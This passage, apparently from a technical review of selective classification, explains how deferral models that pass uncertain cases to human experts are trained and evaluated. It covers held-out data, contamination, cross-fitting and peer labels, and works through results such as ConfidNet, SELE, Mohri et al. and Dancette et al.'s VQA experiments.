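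With α = 1% and 20 candidates, the bound is 20%. The real chance is often lower, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases and so tend to pass or fail together. But methods can fall far short of their targets. Zeighami and colleagues note that some earlier methods often had a precision below 65% when the target was 90%. Precision is the share of the records a system selects that belong to the class it is looking for. *ShiftGuard* (2026) accounts for the search over thresholds by using error bounds that hold for all the candidates at once.

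The same bias affects developers who compare several deferral models and report the result of the best one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, in a study of how to choose among proposed changes to an AI system:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K + E[c]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured results, and h² is the share of the variance in those results that comes from real differences. κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and c is an error that all the candidates share.

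Suppose ten deferral models have the same true C@5%, and their measured values have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then h² is zero and κ₁₀ is about 1.54, so the best model will look about 3.1 points better than it is. If half the variance came from real differences between the models, the overstatement would be half as large.

The shared error c averages zero on fresh data, but it would be positive on the classifier's training data, because the classifier makes fewer errors there and this raises every candidate's estimated coverage. The first term remains even on fresh data, so developers need one fresh sample to choose the model and another to report its coverage.

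This bias is largest when samples are small or candidates are nearly tied, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations of randomized experiments. Near-ties are common among deferral methods. The *Benchmarks* study compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, and at each target coverage it found a leading group of 8 to 14 methods whose error rates did not differ statistically significantly. A new method that beats the others by a point or two may have done so only by chance. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that, for algorithms in general, overfitting during model selection can matter as much as the differences between the algorithms.

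### What a shortfall means for the expert team

The *Benchmarks* study gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loan applications and sends the hardest ones to its staff. The bank may choose the coverage to suit its current staff, or it may set an acceptable error rate, measure the coverage it can reach at that rate, and plan its staffing accordingly. Both plans go wrong if the coverage estimate is too optimistic.

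If the bank sets a target coverage, its staff will have more work than planned by a factor of

(1 − realised coverage) / (1 − target coverage)

The table shows this factor for the softmax thresholds on CIFAR-10.

| Target coverage | Planned deferrals | Actual deferrals | Workload compared with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 39.81% | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 20% | 31.99% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10% | 23.59% | 2.4 times |
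| 95% | 5% | 17.70% | 3.5 times |

Coverage falls short of its target by 9 to 14 points in every case, but the shortfall matters far more at high coverage, where the planned team is small. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review 100. Based on the figures for a 90% target, the model would defer about 236 a day to them. The backlog would grow by 136 a day and reach nearly seven days of work after five days.

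The bank could hire more staff, let applicants wait, or lower the threshold until the model answers 90% of cases. Lowering the threshold raises the error rate on the cases the model answers. On CIFAR-10, when softmax confidence was used to decide which cases to answer, the error rate was 0.63% at 75% coverage and 2.89% at 90%. If the staff rush through the backlog instead, they may make more mistakes, which would make deferring a case less useful than the bank assumed.

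With a target risk, the system may defer too few cases to the staff. In the example with the 2.5% limit, the hospital would conclude that it needs no specialist. It would discover the mistake only by checking answers that the system had accepted, and would then have to find someone to look at 2,000 of every 10,000 photographs.

### Telling a bad ranking from a bad threshold

A system can miss its target because the threshold is in the wrong place or because the score ranks cases badly. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis of the selective-classification gap separates these problems. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, they define the gap at coverage c as

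Δ(c) = ideal accuracy at c − actual accuracy at c

The ideal accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of a. Beyond that it is a/c, since the classifier has to answer some cases it gets wrong. The actual accuracy is measured at the threshold that gives a coverage of exactly c on the population, so a badly placed threshold does not affect Δ(c). Rabanser and Papernot account for errors in choosing the threshold in a separate term.

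They define the ranking error as

ε_rank(c) = E[η(x) | best share c] − E[η(x) | accepted share c]

where η(x) is the probability that the classifier is right on x. The first average is over the cases with the highest η, and the second is over the cases with the highest deferral scores. If the two groups are the same, the ranking error is zero.

The CIFAR-10 results for softmax confidence show both problems in one system. The threshold meant to give 90% coverage gave 76.41%, a threshold error of 13.59 points. At a true coverage of 90%, the error rate was 2.89%. The classifier's overall accuracy was 93.21%, so a perfect confidence score would have given no errors at that coverage, and the gap is 2.89 points of accuracy. Moving the threshold corrects the coverage but doesn't reduce this gap.

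The ranking may not account for the whole gap, since noise in the true classes can also contribute. Rabanser and Papernot's breakdown does not assign a definite share of the gap to each cause, because it is an upper bound whose terms can interact.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the ranking error. A new threshold is enough if overfitting has only raised the training scores, but developers have to change the model or its training data if overfitting has made the deferral model give high scores to the wrong cases. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident probabilities, made the confidence more accurate but barely changed the gap. Averaging five networks reduced the gap the most because it changed the order of the cases.

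A bad ranking can also make it harder to find a good threshold. Many methods assume that the error rate rises as the threshold falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption can fail. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people did not always rise with confidence. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, noisier scores led to more ranking errors and more places where the error rate fell as the threshold fell. A search for the lowest passing threshold can then stop at a chance dip in the error rate.

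### Comparing the curves on training data and fresh data

Developers can check for these problems by drawing two risk-coverage curves with the same classifier and deferral score, one from the classifier's training data and one from fresh labelled cases. They mark the chosen threshold on both curves. If the threshold gives 90% coverage on the training data but 76% on the fresh cases, the scores have shifted, and the expert will get more cases than planned. If the fresh curve shows higher risk at the same coverage, the risk estimated from the training data is too low.

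The fresh curve will nearly always be higher, so developers should also look at the shape of the curves to judge the ranking. A useless score gives a roughly flat curve, since the classifier does no better on the accepted cases than on average. The table compares the earlier example with a version in which the ranking fails on new photographs.

| Coverage | Risk on training data | Risk on fresh data, ranking holds | Risk on fresh data, ranking fails |
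|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |

On the training data, deferring a fifth of the photographs cuts the error rate by three-quarters. If the deferral model ranks new photographs equally well, deferring a fifth of them has the same effect, and a new threshold solves the problem. If the ranking fails on new photographs, deferral doesn't reduce the error rate at any threshold. Luo and colleagues' cross-entropy model was close to this second case, with an AUC of about 51% on new images.

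If the deferral model and the classifier were trained on different data, it is useful to plot a third curve on the deferral model's training data. If that curve falls steeply but the curve on fresh cases is flat, this suggests that the deferral model has overfitted.

The curve measured on fresh cases is also an estimate. With 1,000 fresh photographs, 80% coverage and a true risk of 2.5%, developers would expect 20 errors among the 800 answers, but the measured risk could easily be 1.5% or 3.5%. Rabanser and Papernot recommend resampling the cases many times to see how much the threshold varies. If developers use the fresh cases to choose a new threshold, they need further cases to measure its coverage and risk.

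## Training the deferral model on held-out data

The simplest way to give the deferral model accurate labels and inputs is to train it on examples that the classifier was not trained on. Those examples then can't be used to train the classifier, and the classifier may make too few errors on them for the deferral model to learn from. In one direct comparison, training on held-out examples made the deferral model worse on five of six datasets.

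### The procedure

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled eye photographs, plus others that it keeps for setting the threshold and testing the system.

1. Split the photographs at random, for example into 8,000 for the classifier and 2,000 for the deferral model. All photographs of one patient go in the same part, because a patient's two eyes look alike.
2. Fit the classifier on the 8,000. Decisions about it, such as when to stop training, also use only these photographs.
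3. Freeze the classifier and run it on the 2,000. For each photograph, record the inputs the deferral model will use, such as the classifier's confidence, and a correctness label.
4. Fit the deferral model on these 2,000 records.

If the classifier is still right on 90% of new photographs, it misclassifies about 200 of the 2,000 held-out ones. With the same mix of sharp and blurred photographs as before, it gets about 160 of the 400 blurred ones wrong and about 40 of the 1,600 sharp ones. The deferral model therefore learns realistic error rates and defers the blurred photographs. The classifier's confidences are also realistic, with about 600 of the 2,000 at or below 0.99.

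The hospital should not set its threshold on the same 2,000 photographs, because the deferral model was trained on them. If the hospital later retrained the classifier on all 10,000, the deferral model would have learned from a different classifier's errors. The new classifier would probably make similar mistakes, but the hospital could no longer use the 2,000 photographs to check whether the deferral model still worked.

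Holding out a fifth of the training data will usually make the classifier somewhat less accurate. If accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, the highest coverage possible without errors also falls by one percentage point, and the deferral model has to rank inputs better to make up for it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* adds that a random split can introduce chance variation into both the classifier and the selection function.

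The shortage of errors is often the bigger problem. To collect 200 errors, the hospital needs 2,000 held-out photographs if the classifier is wrong on 10% of them, but 40,000 if it is wrong on 0.5%.

### ConfidNet: training data against held-out data

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière et al., 2019) tested both sources of data with a deferral model called ConfidNet. ConfidNet learns to predict the true class probability described earlier, rather than a correctness label. If the classifier gives "no glaucoma" a probability of 0.9 for an eye that has glaucoma, the softmax confidence is 0.9, but the true class probability is 0.1.

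With K classes, two facts connect this target to errors:

- If the true class probability is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the answer is right.
- If it is below 1/K, some other class must have a higher one, so the answer is wrong.

Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. Nobody knows the true class of a new case, so ConfidNet has to estimate the probability from the classifier's internal features. It passes them through five further layers, which output a score ĉ between 0 and 1, and minimises the average squared error

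(1/N) · Σ (ĉ(xᵢ) − tᵢ)²

where tᵢ is the true class probability of example i. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the layers that compute the features, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

ConfidNet's training target is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. Unlike a correctness label, this target distinguishes a narrow mistake from a confident one, which may help when errors are scarce. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 49.94% with this target and 47.95% with correctness labels and cross-entropy. But fitting the classifier to an example raises the probability it assigns to that example's true class, so this target is also misleading on the classifier's training data.

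These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve for errors. To draw the curve, researchers flag the test images one by one, starting with the lowest deferral score. Precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that have been flagged. A random ranking scores about the same as the classifier's error rate, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

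Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet once on the classifier's training set and once on a validation set containing 10% of the samples. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network (MLP) | 37.70% | 57.34% | 33.41% |
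| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05% | 43.94% | 34.22% |
| SVHN | 48.18% | 50.72% | 47.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36% | 49.94% | 48.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99% | 73.68% | 73.85% |
| CamVid | 48.53% | 50.28% | 50.15% |

Held-out training did better only on CIFAR-100, by 0.17 points. On both MNIST classifiers and SVHN, it did worse than softmax confidence.

The smallest differences mean little, because fine-tuning alone raised ConfidNet's score by one point on CIFAR-100 and two on MNIST, and the training-set column appears to mix results from before and after that stage. Corbière and colleagues' 2020 follow-up averaged five runs on every dataset except CamVid. Held-out training was 0.3 points better on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points worse on CIFAR-10, but both differences were within the variation between runs. The large drops on MNIST remained, and the drop on SVHN grew to 5.5 points.

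### Counting the errors

Corbière and colleagues explain the losses by the number of errors. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a 10% split gives 45,000 for the classifier and 5,000 for the deferral model. At the error rates mentioned earlier, the counts are

errors in the training part = 45,000 × 4.44% ≈ 2,000

errors in the held-out part = 5,000 × 34.04% ≈ 1,700

The deferral model has almost as many errors to learn from in either case. On MNIST, with error rates below 3% on both parts, a split into 54,000 training images and 6,000 held-out images would give at most 1,620 training errors and 180 held-out errors. If the two error rates were equal, the training part would contain nine times as many errors.

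The 2020 results allow an estimate for the other datasets as well. They include the area under the risk-coverage curve, and the excess of that area over the best possible ranking. Subtracting the excess leaves the best possible area, which depends only on the classifier's error rate e:

best possible area = e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e)

Solving for e gives 33% for CIFAR-100, close to the reported 34%. The table shows the results of the same method for the other datasets, assuming that a tenth of each standard training set was held out. The last column shows the change in ConfidNet's score, in percentage points, when it was trained on held-out data instead of the training data.

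| Dataset | Held-out images | Error rate | Held-out errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 6,000 | 0.8% | about 50 | −13.6 |
| MNIST, simple network | 6,000 | 2.1% | about 130 | −21.5 |
| SVHN | 7,300 | 4.6% | about 340 | −5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 8.7% | about 440 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 34% | about 1,700 | +0.3 |

The losses are large below about 350 errors and negligible above 400. This pattern supports the explanation, although five results are too few to establish a cutoff and the two MNIST results are in the reverse of the expected order.

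On CIFAR-100, the held-out set had a ninth as many images as the training set and slightly fewer errors, yet it produced an equally good deferral model. The label on each held-out image was apparently more informative than the label on a training image. The training set made the classifier's error rate look almost eight times too low, but this did little visible harm to the ranking. Fitting may have lowered the error rates of easy and hard images by similar factors, as in the example with sharp and blurred photographs.

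The precision-recall score measures only the ranking, so a version of ConfidNet trained on the classifier's training data could score well and still need a new threshold.

The comparison does not measure the effect of a weaker classifier, because Corbière and colleagues deliberately used classifiers about as accurate as those in their other tests. They warn that a larger validation set would worsen the classifier's predictions. The experiment also changed both the number of images and their source, so it cannot show how the two sources compare at equal size.

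### Giving the deferral score half the data

Franc and colleagues avoid the small held-out set by training the deferral score on as much data as the classifier. They develop two losses, REG and SELE, for learning an uncertainty score s that is high when the classifier is likely to be wrong. The classifier's loss on held-out example i is ℓᵢ, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

REG is ordinary regression on that loss:

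REG = (1/n) · Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − s(xᵢ))²

With enough data and a flexible enough score, the best s(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong on x. SELE only tries to put the examples in the right order:

SELE = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ · [s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xⱼ)]

The square bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For each error, the sum counts the examples that are at least as uncertain, including the error itself. The loss is smallest when the errors have the highest uncertainty. Franc and colleagues replace the bracket with log(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ))) to make the loss smooth enough for training.

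In the earlier table of ten photographs, the wrong answers are in positions 5, 8 and 10. Their counts are 6, 3 and 1, so SELE is 10/100 = 0.10. If the three errors were in the last three positions, SELE would be 6/100 = 0.06. Franc and colleagues proved that, without ties, the area under the risk-coverage curve is at least SELE and less than twice SELE. Here the area, which is the average of the ten selective risks, is about 0.128.

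Franc and colleagues tested the losses on 11 classification datasets with between 6,435 and 581,012 examples. For nine of the datasets, they used 30% of the data to train the classifier and 10% to tune it, another 30% and 10% to train and tune the score, and the remaining 20% for testing. The classifiers and scores were simple linear models, and the researchers chose datasets with many examples per feature to limit overfitting.

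With logistic regression as the classifier, SELE had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than the classifier's own top class probability on nine of the 11 datasets, while REG did so on only four. With support vector machines, which do not output probabilities, SELE did better than the usual distance-based confidence on all 11.

The number of errors again helps explain the results. Multiplying each score's training sample by the logistic classifier's test error rate gives fewer than 300 errors for three datasets:

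| Dataset | Errors for training the score | Area, top class probability | Area, SELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendigit | about 175 | 0.69% | 1.55% |
| Phishing | about 210 | 0.76% | 0.75% |
| Sattelite | about 290 | 3.83% | 3.68% |

SELE more than doubled the area on Pendigit, where about 175 errors were available to fit the score's 170 parameters. On the other two, the differences were within the variation between splits. The remaining eight datasets had roughly 600 to 3,200 errors each, and SELE improved the ranking on seven of them. On the eighth, Covtype, the area rose from 16.49% to 17.58% even though about 3,200 errors were available.

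These experiments show that a score learned from held-out data can beat the classifier's confidence, but not that splitting is the best use of the data. Every method used a classifier trained on the same reduced sample, whereas a hospital that thresholds the classifier's confidence could also train the classifier on the data held out for the deferral model. Franc and colleagues also did not compare these scores with ones trained on the classifier's own data, and they leave learning the classifier and the scores from one training set to future work. With deep networks, REG and SELE were among the weakest methods in the *Benchmarks* study.

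### Labelling the mistakes of a finished model

Holding out data does not weaken a classifier that someone else has already trained. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) studied a language model that rewrites a sentence from a Wikipedia article so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. There are many good ways to rewrite a sentence, so a computer cannot label an output as correct or wrong by comparing it with one reference answer. Mohri and colleagues therefore judged 2,000 outputs by hand, spending several minutes on some, and found 220 wrong.

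The deferral model was trained on 1,500 examples and tested on 500, and this was repeated with four different splits. Each training set contained only about 165 errors. The deferral model was itself a large language model already fine-tuned for the rewriting task, and it read both the original passage and the proposed sentence.

Mohri and colleagues trained it with a loss that includes the cost of deferring, c. Write r for the deferral model's output, with r > 0 meaning "accept", and a for the correctness label, which is +1 for a good output and −1 for a bad one. The loss is

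exp((α/2)(r − a)) + c · exp(−βr)

The first term penalises acceptance. With α = 4, it is about 55 times larger for a bad output than for a good one. The second term penalises deferral. If α and β satisfy

2βc/α = c · exp(α/2) + (1 − c) · exp(−α/2)

then the best r is positive exactly when the output's probability of being right is above 1 − c, as in Chow's rule. The threshold is therefore built in at zero, and developers train a new model for each cost.

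The table compares the methods near an error rate of 5%. Accepting every output would give an error rate of 11%.

| Method | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| New loss, c = 0.07 | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| New loss, c = 0.05 | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.1% | 64.4% |
| Language model's own score | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 5.0% | 93.6% |

The paper's text pairs 90.6% coverage with an error rate of 5.1%, but its detailed results give 5.5%. At the same error rate, coverage was about 24 percentage points higher with the new loss than with cross-entropy. Part of the gap may be noise, because Mohri and colleagues set the cross-entropy threshold on half of each validation set, which contains only about 28 errors, and the resulting coverage varied by about 10 points between splits.

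Both learned models did better than the language model's own score, despite having few errors to learn from. One likely reason is that the deferral model could already do the task and only had to learn what a bad rewrite looks like, whereas ConfidNet's added layers had to learn to recognise MNIST errors from scratch.

Mohri and colleagues also tested two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. For each, they trained the classifier on 30,000 images and the deferral model on another 30,000. If the classifiers were as accurate on the second group as on the test images (85.3% and 79.1%), the deferral model had about 4,400 and 6,300 errors to learn from. The new loss generally beat the alternatives again, though softmax confidence was a much stronger competitor. Adding the classifier's confidence to the deferral model's inputs was important, and the deferral model can use this confidence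 more easily when it comes from held-out images.

The hand-made labels record the mistakes of one model, so a team that replaces the model has to judge the new model's outputs by hand.

### When nobody knows what the classifier was trained on

A hospital or company that uses an already trained classifier may also be unable to check that its data is held out, because the developers may not publish the training data. The examples it sets aside may have been in that training data, which researchers call contamination. If so, the deferral model can still learn from the misleading labels and inputs that held-out data is meant to avoid.

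Mohri and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difficulty. Their language model, mT5, had learned from a huge collection of web pages, which probably included Wikipedia. Its fine-tuning data for the rewriting task and the 2,000 test passages both came from English Wikipedia. Mohri and colleagues report no check for overlap. The labels could not have leaked into training, because they made them by hand afterwards, but the model may have been more familiar with these passages than with new text.

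The measured error rate may be realistic if the system will only process old Wikipedia articles, because the model's familiarity with them is part of normal use. It may be too low if the system will process newly written articles. The held-out examples need to be as unfamiliar to the model as the cases it will receive.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of examples it has seen and 10% of examples it has not. If 30% of a held-out set is contaminated, the measured error rate is

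0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

A set of 2,000 examples would then contain about 146 errors instead of 200. If the contamination were spread evenly, the deferral model could probably still learn a useful ranking. But if half of the blurred photographs came from a public collection that the classifier had seen, and its error rate on that half was 1%, the error rate for all blurred photographs would appear to be about 20% instead of 40%. The deferral model would learn to rely too much on the classifier in cases that need a specialist.

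Developers can reduce the risk of contamination by using private records or examples created after the model's training data was collected. They can also check for contamination by comparing error rates on old public examples and new private ones of similar difficulty. This test needs a large sample. With 500 examples in each group, a difference between 7.3% and 10% could easily be chance, while with 2,000 in each group it would be about three times its standard error. A difference doesn't prove contamination, because the new examples may be harder.

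### When splitting pays

Holding out data is most attractive when the classifier is already trained. Labeling new data then takes time and money but doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and the original training set may not be available.

If the same data must serve both models, developers can compare the number of errors each source would supply. Let s be the held-out share, and let e_train and e_new be the classifier's error rates on training and new examples. The held-out part contains more errors when

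s / (1 − s) > e_train / e_new

For CIFAR-100, this requires a held-out share above about 11.5%, so the 10% split fell just short. For the classifier with error rates of 0.5% and 10%, a share of 5% is enough. If the two error rates are equal, as they nearly were on MNIST, more than half of the data would have to be held out. In that case there is little reason to do so, because labels from the training data are already realistic.

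A held-out error is usually more useful than a training error, so splitting the data can help even below this break-even point. But the absolute number of held-out errors also matters. In the ConfidNet and SELE experiments, held-out training gave no clear benefit with fewer than about 350 errors, and usually did no harm with more than 400. Mohri and colleagues succeeded with 165 by starting from a large model that could already do the task. A deferral model with many parameters and no such starting point could need far more than 400.

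If a hospital has 3,000 photographs and a classifier that is right on 95% of new ones, holding out a fifth would give the deferral model 600 photographs to train on, with only about 30 errors among them. The hospital would probably do better to use softmax confidence as its deferral score and keep the 600 photographs for setting the threshold.

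## Cross-fitting: judging each example with a model that has not seen it

A held-out set gives the deferral model accurate labels, but only for examples withheld from the classifier's training. Cross-fitting provides such labels for the whole training set. Developers split the data into parts called folds. For each fold, they train a temporary classifier on all the other folds, then label each example in the held-out fold by whether that classifier gets it right. They then train the final classifier on all the data. This takes several training runs instead of one, and the labels record the temporary classifiers' mistakes, which may differ from the final classifier's.

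### Where the idea comes from

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training a second model on how a first model behaves on examples left out of its training. The method is best known as a way to combine several models, but Wolpert also described a version for a single model that predicts numbers:

1. Leave out one training example, train the model on the rest, and record its error on the missing example.
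2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Train a second model to predict these errors. Its inputs are the example itself and the direction and distance to the nearest example in the remaining data.
4. Train the original model on all the data. For a new case, predict the error and subtract half of it from the model's answer.

In one test, Wolpert sampled 100 points from each of 1,000 random cubic curves and joined neighbouring points with straight lines to predict the rest. Without the correction, the squared error was on average 1.9 times as large. A deferral model would use the same error prediction to decide whether to pass the case on. Wolpert's method computes each example's error and distances from a training set that leaves that example out. If the example had stayed in, its nearest neighbour would have been itself, at a distance of zero.

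Platt scaling, a method from 2000, applies the idea to classifier confidence. A support vector machine gives each case a score f, which is not a probability. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give the conversion as

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

where A and B are two numbers fitted to labelled examples. Training leaves many of the machine's own examples at a score of exactly +1 or −1, and new cases do not pile up there. The cross-validated version therefore splits the data into three parts, trains on two, scores the third, and rotates. It fits A and B to the pooled scores.

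Platt scaling also guards against overfitting by the second model. It replaces the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 positive examples, their target is about 0.98, so the fitted probabilities are less likely to be extreme. Scikit-learn has long automated the cross-validation. Its *Probability calibration* guide recommends calibrating on data not used for fitting and describes a tool that does so fold by fold.

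### The procedure for a deferral model

With N folds, the steps are:

1. Split the labelled examples into N folds, keeping related examples together, such as all photographs of one patient.
2. For each fold, train a classifier on the other N − 1 folds, with the settings planned for the final classifier.
3. Run that classifier on the fold it missed and record a correctness label for each example.
4. Train the final classifier on all the data.
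5. Pool the labels from all the folds and train the deferral model on them.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 eye photographs and a classifier that is right on 99.5% of its training photographs and 90% of new ones. It assumes that training on 8,000 photographs instead of 10,000 does not change accuracy.

| Source of labels | Photographs for the final classifier | Labelled photographs for the deferral model | Errors among them |
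|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's training data | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 50 |
| Held-out fifth | 8,000 | 2,000 | about 200 |
| Cross-fitting with five folds | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 |

Cross-fitting could therefore help where held-out data contained too few errors. In the ConfidNet experiments, the convolutional network made only about 50 errors on a held-out tenth of MNIST. At the same error rate, cross-fitting all 60,000 training images would give about 480.

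### Learning from Your Peers

*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) compared all three sources of labels. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as "What colour is the bus?". The final classifier's "peers" are the fold models that label the data.

Dancette and colleagues used data from VQA v2, a standard collection of such questions. Part A had 443,757 questions and part B had 86,138. They used another 21,878 for validation and 106,338 for testing. They used ten folds and kept all questions about an image in the same fold.

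The deferral model was a small two-layer network. Its inputs were the classifier's internal features for the image, the question and the answer, and for some classifiers also the answer's probability. It learned to predict the answer's accuracy, which can fall between 0 and 1 because the benchmark gives partial credit when only some human annotators gave the same answer.

The study tested three classifiers. CLIP-ViL picks from a fixed list of answers. OFA-Base (180 million parameters) and OFA-Large (470 million) generate their answers and had more general training beforehand. The table shows coverage on the test questions at two risk levels. "Same data" means the classifier and the deferral model both learned from A and B, with labels from the classifier itself. "Held-out" means the classifier learned from A and the deferral model from B.

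| Classifier | Risk | Classifier's own confidence | Same data | Held-out | Peer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 1% | 5.54% | 6.45% | 15.79% | 18.40% |
| CLIP-ViL | 5% | 34.84% | 34.26% | 37.79% | 38.65% |
| OFA-Base | 1% | 14.88% | 26.64% | 23.78% | 27.71% |
| OFA-Base | 5% | 46.15% | 50.80% | 49.16% | 51.64% |
| OFA-Large | 1% | 16.31% | 31.47% | 30.86% | 32.92% |
| OFA-Large | 5% | 53.83% | 58.80% | 58.05% | 59.43% |

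Peer labels gave the highest coverage in every row. For CLIP-ViL, same-data training made the deferral model almost useless, and at 5% risk it did slightly worse than the classifier's own confidence. For both OFA models, same-data training did better than held-out training.

The comparison between same-data training and peer labels isolates the effect of the labels, because both used the same classifier and questions. For CLIP-ViL, switching to peer labels nearly tripled coverage at 1% risk and raised it by more than four points at 5% risk. For OFA-Base, the gain was about one point at both risk levels.

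Small differences in coverage at 1% risk are not very reliable. Adding part B to OFA-Base's training data raised the coverage achieved using its own confidence from 3.45% to 14.88%, although its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Adding the same data for OFA-Large lowered this coverage from 20.57% to 16.31%. The OFA-Large results are averages of five runs, while the others are from single runs.

### Why one classifier suffered and another did not

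Dancette and colleagues conjecture that CLIP-ViL had overfitted more than OFA-Base. CLIP-ViL was 87.40% accurate on its training questions and 70.72% accurate on the test questions, compared with 82.92% and 75.18% for OFA-Base. CLIP-ViL's test error rate was thus about 2.3 times its training error rate, while OFA-Base's was about 1.5 times.

The conjecture fits these figures, but two classifiers are little evidence, especially since they also differ in design, earlier training and the features they pass to the deferral model. Even a classifier with 87.40% accuracy makes the equivalent of about 67,000 errors on some 530,000 training questions, so a shortage of errors is not a good alternative explanation.

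The ConfidNet results on CIFAR-100 seem to conflict with this, since training on fitted data did little harm to the ranking. The metrics may explain part of the difference. ConfidNet's metric covers the whole ranking, whereas coverage at 1% risk depends on the answers with the highest scores. For CLIP-ViL, same-data training also did most of its harm among those answers. At 10% risk, same-data training gave 56.07% coverage, slightly above the 55.65% from held-out training. A deferral model trained on fitted labels may still separate easy questions from hard ones in general, while giving its highest scores to some wrong answers.

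Dancette and colleagues also tested OFA-Base on visual entailment, where the model decides whether a sentence follows from an image, contradicts it, or does neither. Coverage at 1% risk was 12.04% with the classifier's own confidence, 12.62% with same-data training, 13.19% with held-out training and 16.57% with peer labels. So the same classifier design can benefit much more from peer labels on one task than on another.

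### How much of the gain comes from extra data?

The comparison between peer labels and held-out training is harder to interpret. With peer labels, the deferral model trained on more than six times as many questions, and the classifier trained on about a fifth more. This extra data could explain the gain even if a peer label is no better than a held-out one.

Two further experiments help to separate these effects. In one, Dancette and colleagues trained OFA-Base's deferral model on random parts of the peer-labelled data:

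| Share of A and B | Questions | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 26,000 | 22.62% | 46.10% |
| 10% | about 53,000 | 23.30% | 47.97% |
| 25% | about 132,000 | 26.03% | 50.15% |
| 50% | about 265,000 | 26.84% | 51.04% |
| 100% | about 530,000 | 27.71% | 51.64% |

Part B has about 86,000 questions, or 16% of the total. Interpolating between the 10% and 25% rows, we estimate that the same number of peer labels would give coverage of roughly 24.4% at 1% risk and 48.9% at 5% risk. Held-out training gave 23.78% and 49.16%. The two kinds of label were about equally useful per question, and cross-fitting had the advantage of supplying more labels.

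The other experiment kept the classifier trained only on A. Its deferral model learned from A with peer labels and from B with the classifier's own labels, which were accurate because the classifier had not seen B. Coverage at 1% risk was 26.03% for OFA-Base and 32.05% for OFA-Large, up from 23.78% and 30.86% with held-out training. Both methods used the same classifiers, so the increase came from adding the peer-labelled questions from A. It was a little over half of the total gain from held-out training to full cross-fitting. The rest came with the switch to a classifier trained on all the data.

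Going from 5% to 25% of the questions added 3.4 points of coverage at 1% risk, while going from 25% to 100% added only 1.7. So a team with a very large held-out set would gain less from cross-fitting than a team with a small one.

### Results with adversarial questions

Dancette and colleagues also mixed in questions from AdVQA, a collection that people wrote specifically to defeat existing models. With 10% of these among the test questions, coverage at 1% risk fell for every method:

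| Classifier | Classifier's own confidence | Same data | Held-out | Peer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 2.60% | 2.97% | 12.69% | 15.22% |
| OFA-Base | 1.74% | 19.72% | 18.32% | 21.58% |
| OFA-Large | 1.30% | 22.68% | 23.53% | 25.38% |

These figures assume the best threshold for each test mixture. In a more realistic test, Dancette and colleagues chose the threshold on ordinary validation questions. An accepted answer earned up to one point if it was at least partly right and lost 100 points if it was entirely wrong. A deferred question scored zero.

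On ordinary questions, OFA-Base earned 12.9 points per 100 questions with same-data training, 12.5 with held-out training and 16.3 with peer labels. When 10% of the questions were adversarial, the scores were 2.9, 9.1 and 10.9, respectively. Same-data training did about as well as held-out training on ordinary questions, but the resulting deferral model accepted more wrong answers when some questions were adversarial.

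### Cross-fitted thresholds

Cross-fitting can also set a confidence threshold without a learned deferral model. *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) does this with an algorithm called SCROSS, for two-class problems with a target coverage c. The confidence is the larger of s(x) and 1 − s(x), where s(x) is the estimated probability of the positive class.

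1. Split the training data into K folds with the same balance of classes.
2. For each fold, train a classifier on the others and record its confidence on each example in the fold.
3. Pool the confidences and find their 1 − c quantile, θ̂.
4. Split the pooled confidences at random into two halves and find the same quantile in each, θ₁ and θ₂.
5. Combine the three quantiles into the threshold θ.
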